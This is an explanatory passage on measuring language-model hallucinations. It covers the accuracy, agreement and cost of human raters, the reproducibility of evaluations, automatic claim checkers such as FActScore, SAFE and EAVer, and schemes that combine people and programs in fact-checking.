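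Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether a short training session makes crowd workers better raters on a different task, guessing whether a person or a program had written a story, news article or recipe. Without training, workers were right 57.9% of the time when the program was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. They also hardly agreed with each other. In a sample of 150 explanations for their answers, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content.

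The researchers then tested three kinds of training with new workers:

1. Written instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and to be wary of relying on grammar, spelling or style.
2. Three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation.
3. Three practice pairs of one human and one GPT-3 text, again with answers and explanations.

The best result was 55%. Only the practice texts significantly improved results overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Including examples did make workers pay more attention to content.

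The experiment by Clark and colleagues shows what untrained readers look at when they guess who wrote a text. Judging whether the text is true is a different task, since human-written articles can also contain errors. But a rater who relies on form will accept a false description such as "former Minister of Finance in Poland" because its spelling and grammar are perfect.

Newer evidence also shows that crowd workers often differ from other human raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, with 20 texts from each. Crowd workers' agreement with other human coders averaged 0.199 on Krippendorff's alpha, while language models averaged 0.329. Both figures are low, and the tasks were not fact-checks.

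The "experts" in these studies were very different kinds of people. Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts themselves, Karpinska and colleagues used teachers, and Wu and Aji used graduates. Patience and skill at finding sources are probably the most useful qualifications for checking an appositive, and a master's degree doesn't guarantee either.

### Pairs and single ratings

Karpinska and colleagues also tested whether a side-by-side display helps crowd workers. They showed new workers a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt and asked for separate ratings of both. The difference in quality then became much clearer:

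| What workers saw | Human stories, coherence | GPT-2, coherence | Human stories, relevance | GPT-2, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Both stories | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |

However, individual workers did not agree with each other any better. Krippendorff's alpha for the coherence of GPT-2's stories was 0.05 when workers saw one story and 0.04 when they saw both. Showing the stories side by side gave workers a common point of comparison, which improved the averages, but many individual ratings were still close to random.

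In chatbot tests, the results also depend on what the rater is doing. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with a similar model that had not been trained on dialogue datasets. When workers chose between the two models' next replies during a chat, BlenderBot won most of the later turns in 93% of conversations. When workers instead read two finished conversations and said which speaker they would rather talk to, BlenderBot won 70% of the time. Smith and colleagues think that a senseless reply is more obvious to someone taking part in the conversation. Part of the difference comes from the counting, because a model that wins 82% of individual turns will win the majority of turns in more than 82% of conversations.

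Smith and colleagues also checked how much each method's results varied over time. Both pairwise methods and yes/no ratings of single replies were fairly stable, while scores from 1 to 5 for a whole conversation varied more. This gives some support to yes/no labels like those in the KILM test, although their raters judged qualities such as interestingness, not truth.

There is also some evidence for asking several questions together. In the pairwise chats, each worker answered only one question, and the results were similar whether it was about preference, humanness or interest. When workers rated single replies with all three questions on the screen, they called 70% of BlenderBot's replies human-like but only 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions together helps people distinguish the criteria. In Wu and Aji's experiment, however, separate questions did not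 make the crowd better at spotting errors.

### Agreement on preferences and on facts

Two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong. *MindTailor* (2026), citing Zheng and colleagues, reports that two people choosing between chatbot answers agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate label, and 81% when comparisons with ties were left out. The second figure is higher partly because leaving out ties removes many of the hardest cases. It also makes agreement by chance more likely, because raters have two options instead of three. If people used all the options equally often, the two figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.62.

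Clear rules can produce higher agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs on four criteria and chose one of four labels, including two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. In Wu and Aji's experiment, where people simply picked the better answer, the kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.08.

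When two people disagree on a question of fact, at least one of them must be wrong, unless they understand the claim or the rules differently. They can often settle the disagreement by comparing their sources. The annotators who checked short factual answers for Valjakka and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.81, higher than any of these figures for preferences. But the raters who looked for factual errors in dialogue for Li and colleagues had a kappa of 0.415 across all their questions, so asking about facts does not guarantee high agreement.

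High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are false, 4 of them obviously so. Two raters who flag only those 4 agree on all 100 replies and have a kappa of 1, but both miss the other 16. Something similar may have happened in a study by Hosking and colleagues. In their first experiment, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which they considered good. In their second experiment, workers recruited in the same way missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

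Researchers need outputs with carefully verified errors to measure how many errors raters miss. They could mix these outputs into the test and report the share of errors that raters catch. Requiring raters to save the page they relied on would also show whether they had searched, but none of these experiments measured how much this requirement helps.

Of the 64 human evaluations of hallucination that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 27 didn't report agreement between raters. Twenty reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. Perhaps researchers with low agreement tend to leave it out, since reviewers may hold it against them. Only 22 of the 64 described any quality control, such as a pilot study or rater training.

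### Repeating an evaluation

Another way to test human judgements is to repeat an evaluation with different people. ReproHum, a project involving many institutions, does this for published studies of language software. Its organisers found surprisingly few earlier evaluations suitable for repeating. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related series of shared tasks, held every year since 2021, in which research groups repeat evaluations and compare the results.

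*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a study on explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, raters ranked three explanations by coverage: a reference and one from each of two models. They did not have to say whether the explanations were true. The scores differed slightly from the original ones, but the main conclusions held.

Two groups repeated an evaluation of DExperts, a method for controlling what a language model writes, and reached different results. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the original fluency results. They had limited information about the first study and no access to its participants or their individual answers. Their own participants were more inclined to prefer one of the systems' responses. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, raters again judged DExperts texts to be less toxic and more fluent, but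 gave higher scores to all the methods, including the baselines.

Higher scores for every method may leave the ranking unchanged, but they are another reason not to compare one study's hallucination rates with another's.

*QRA++* (2025) draws on 513 pairs of original and repeated scores, nearly all from metrics, and several hundred more pairs, nearly all from human evaluations. It notes that repeated evaluations rarely give the same scores, even when a formula computes them. A second lab may, for example, use different software or generate the outputs again. *QRA++* also notes that researchers have mostly described such repeats as successes or failures, without a common measure of how close the scores were.

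## What human fact-checking costs and how much of it machines can do

Pairwise tests quickly become expensive as the number of systems grows. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if three raters judge every pair on 100 items, they make 15 × 100 × 3 = 4,500 judgements. Rating each output separately takes 6 × 100 × 3 = 1,800. The difference in work can be even larger, because each pairwise judgement requires checking two outputs. Each output appears in five pairs, so three raters would look up its claims 15 times in total.

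### Fewer comparisons

Researchers can save work by comparing every system with the same baseline, which takes five sets of comparisons, or 1,500 judgements. But the five other systems are then never compared directly with each other. To compare two of them, a researcher has to subtract one result from the other. If the two results are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either one. A very weak baseline is a poor choice because every system will beat it nearly every time.

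Another way is to judge only a sample of the pairs and fit a rating model. The best known is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which gives each system $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, the model predicts that A will beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Elo ratings use the same curve but change after every vote, whereas Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once.

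The model works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the systems and a single scale describes them reasonably well. It also gives only relative strengths, so researchers still need a yes/no label for each output to measure hallucination rates.

Every design needs new human judgements to score a new system. ROUGE can score a seventh system in seconds because the reference stays the same. But a researcher who knows that one description of Jaresko is true still has to check a different description. The seventh system therefore needs 300 new ratings, or 300 new comparisons with the baseline. Researchers can reuse only the evidence, such as a saved page with Jaresko's dates in office.

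### Prices and times

For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to check each short biography written by a language model. Freelancers first corrected a machine-made list of the claims in the biography. Others, with experience in fact-checking, then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, so checking each claim cost about 10 to 15 cents. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for about 10 to 16 minutes of work.

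That is about the least time careful checking takes, because the raters used a single source, only 10% of the biographies had a second rater, and each rater checked three biographies of the same person together. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar speed for dialogue. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims against supplied passages in under seven hours, or less than 30 seconds per claim.

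Checking takes longer when people have to search the web. In a Google DeepMind experiment (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*), 475 people checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. They averaged 25 sentences an hour, or 2.4 minutes each. At that speed, the 1,800 single ratings of six systems would take about 71 hours if each output were one sentence. The 4,500 pairwise judgements would take up to 357 hours, or about half that if one search always served both outputs. Each task in the KILM test, with 600 judgements, would take at most 48 hours.

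Fact-checking takes even longer in expert subjects. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates checked ten answers to research questions, containing a little over 120 claims. The work took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the cited papers before judging whether the answers described them correctly.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* has the highest price, a total of about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. That is at least 48 times the price per claim in *FActScore*. The claims came from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and a program had already collected up to ten web pages for each one. Using three annotators explains a factor of three, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from having to read several pages on subjects such as medicine and nuclear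 energy. The pages weren't enough to settle 29% of the claims.

Checking only the beginning of a long answer saves work but would overstate a model's accuracy, since Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and adds less certain ones. Checking a random selection of claims from the whole answer avoids this bias.

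### How a program does the rater's work

Most automatic fact-checkers follow roughly the same steps as a careful rater:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, replacing "she" with "Natalie Jaresko".
3. It searches for evidence, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. It compares the claim with the evidence and labels it as supported or not.
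5. The program reports the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Min and colleagues built an early version without the second step. It retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, added the claim and asked a language model "True or False?". Their reported error of below 2% is the difference between the checker's overall score for a model and the human score, not the share of claims it got wrong. It also depends on choosing the best version of the checker for each model. One version came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but its score for PerplexityAI, which searches the web, was 9.9 points too low.

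A checker's overall score for a model can be close to the human score even when many of its judgements are wrong, because passing unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones can cancel out. Giving every model 50% would miss the human score for InstructGPT by only 7.5 points. The version of the checker that used ChatGPT judged single claims better than the version whose overall scores were closest to the human scores for text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT. But it passed too many unsupported claims, which raised its overall scores.

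Even the first step, extracting the claims to check, is unreliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 weren't claims.

### SAFE and its successors

Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It runs five searches per claim by default, using earlier results to write the next query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. They called its performance "superhuman", which started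 a debate.

The comparison was not quite fair to the human annotators. Their labels came from *FActScore*, which required them to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. An annotator who followed the instructions perfectly could still do worse than SAFE on a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving three annotators full access to the internet. The annotators labelled 786 claims from biographies, and the majority label served as the standard. The table also includes BAFE, the researchers' checker, which looks at Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim.

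| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE cost about an eighth of the $4 that Min and colleagues paid people, and BAFE about a sixtieth. BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches, probably because a Wikipedia page gives more context than the snippets in search results. Zhao and colleagues also saw many duplicates among SAFE's results.

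Snippets are a bigger problem for technical claims, where the evidence may be in a table or footnote. Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the cited pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it has enough evidence, up to a limit. Its judgements of whether a source supported a claim matched two postgraduates' joint labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

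Long research reports show a larger gap. In *DeepFact* (2026), the best of the older checkers was right on 58.5% of claims, and a new one that investigates each claim in depth was right on 83.4%. More searching didn't always help. When another system, GPT-Researcher, searched more deeply, its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

Most recent work tries to cut the number of searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two examples: VeriFastScore, which extracts and labels all the claims in about one pass, and FaStFact, which skips the search when the model is already confident. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to group claims about the same subject. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the whole group and writes a short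 note on the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

EAVer was compared with earlier checkers on a set of answers labelled by people. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't get a high score by marking every claim as supported. The search counts are averages over this set and one other.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
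|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

The last column matters most for measuring hallucinations. Even EAVer passed more than a third of the unsupported claims, so its reported error rates would probably be too low. If it misses more errors from one model than from another, it can also rank the two in the wrong order, as human raters can. EAVer's shortcut adds another risk, because the model never looks up a false claim that it is confident about.

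The ranking of the checkers is less certain than it appears in the table. Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording was similar enough to a claim on the human list. FIRE's claims matched one on that list much less often than EAVer's did, so the two scores cover different sets of claims.

A model can now compare claims with evidence very cheaply. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a GPT model compared medical claims with retrieved evidence in 27,751 requests for $149.82, or about half a cent per request, not counting retrieval. Searching for evidence costs more, and *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that web searches, at 2.5 cents each, make up about two thirds of the cost of checking an article by machine. Checking an article can cost more than 20 cents, even if generating it with a cheap model cost only 0.1 cents.

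Programs can also make pairwise judgements. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), LLM judges chose between two long factual answers with the help of a fact-checking tool. The tool improved every judge tested, and judges using it agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. Without the tool, GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on the prompt.

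Checking claims can't reveal what an answer leaves out. A model that writes one true sentence about Jaresko gets a perfect score. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, describe a simple remedy from SAFE's creators, which sets a target of $K$ true claims:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{K},\ 1\right)$$

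If the target is 20 supported claims, an answer with ten gets 0.5. But this score counts trivial facts as much as important ones and doesn't show which facts are missing. Dejl and colleagues instead compare the answer with a set of texts that should contain everything important. Asking a language model directly what was missing worked surprisingly well compared with their more elaborate methods, but it was less robust.

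### Claims that depend on earlier turns

The second step, rewriting claims to stand alone, is much harder in conversation because pronouns often refer to earlier turns. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation* that FActScore ignores those turns. When a reply about the actress Diane Lane states that "she" also stars in another film, FActScore cannot identify who "she" is. Their version of the metric gives the checker the conversation so far and adds the label "not enough information".

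Lewis and colleagues go further by keeping a list of claims from earlier turns. Their checker, VISTA, extracts every claim from a new reply, including implied ones. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields both the fact about embroidery and the statement that the speaker didn't know it. VISTA then compares each claim with the supplied passage and the list. It adds verified claims and personal statements to the list, so it can detect when a chatbot gives Monet as its favourite painter and later names someone else.

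Across four dialogue datasets, VISTA detected hallucinations substantially better than FActScore and an ordinary LLM judge, especially when it ran on smaller models. However, it measures whether a response is faithful to the passage rather than whether it is true.

When the three students labelled replies from the four datasets claim by claim, they disagreed with the original labels in 26.4% of turns. In 52 of the 227 turns, they found something unverifiable in a reply that the dataset had marked as verifiable. In 18 of these turns, this was a subjective or uncertain statement, but the other 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims. The students may have looked more carefully because they saw one claim at a time, though their instructions also differed from the original ones. Either way, a checker that disagrees with the original labels may sometimes be right.

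Whole conversations are also harder for the chatbots. Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more in later turns, as they built on their own earlier mistakes. Even with web search, about 30% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, were hallucinated.

### People who check facts with AI help

Programs and people make different mistakes, so combining them could work better than using either alone. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, using labels from especially careful raters as the standard. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took the most common verdict as the checker's answer and used the share of runs that agreed with it to measure confidence.

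The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several people raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Links and quotations from the AI's search helped most. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the majority vote of people who saw the evidence with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%.

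When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, their accuracy rose to 86% if the AI was right, but they followed it when it was wrong and did significantly worse than people without help. The gains and losses largely cancelled out. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent this.

The evidence also no longer made a significant difference once the raters had practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. Sending people the sentences on which the AI had low confidence still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

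The best combination mislabelled about 167 sentences. The published percentages imply that about 125 of these had high-confidence AI labels, so no person checked them. Better help for raters can't correct those errors. To find them, people would also have to check some of the high-confidence labels.

### Machines on everything, people on a sample

A common arrangement is therefore to let a program check every output and have people check a random sample, along with cases where the program is unsure or two labels conflict. The random sample has to include claims that the program passed, since otherwise nobody will find the errors it missed. It also lets researchers correct the program's overall error rate:

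$$\text{Corrected rate} = \text{program's rate on all claims} + (\text{human rate} - \text{program's rate})_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose a program flags 12% of 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 400, people flag 14% and the program flags 13%, so adding the one-point difference to 12% gives a corrected rate of 13%. If the people and the program disagree on only 12 of the 400 claims, the standard error of the correction is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for an estimate from the 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on 44, the standard error is still about 1.7, so the program barely improves the estimate. To compare two models, researchers need a human-checked sample from each, because the program may miss more of one model's errors.

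Cases that people check because the labels conflict can't be treated as a random sample in this calculation, because they are harder than average and would distort the rate. They are useful for correcting individual labels, as in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, where fixed rules settled 98% of the factuality labels and two additional annotators discussed the rest.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used this division of labour on the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. A program extracted 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries and compared them with the web pages that the summaries cited. At $7.50 per claim, doing this by hand would have cost about $735,000. Instead, people checked samples from both the extraction and the comparison, and settled their remaining disagreements by adjudication. They found an incorrectly extracted claim in 15 of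 the 100 extraction samples. They agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 on which extracted claims were wrong and 0.94 on whether the cited pages supported the claims.
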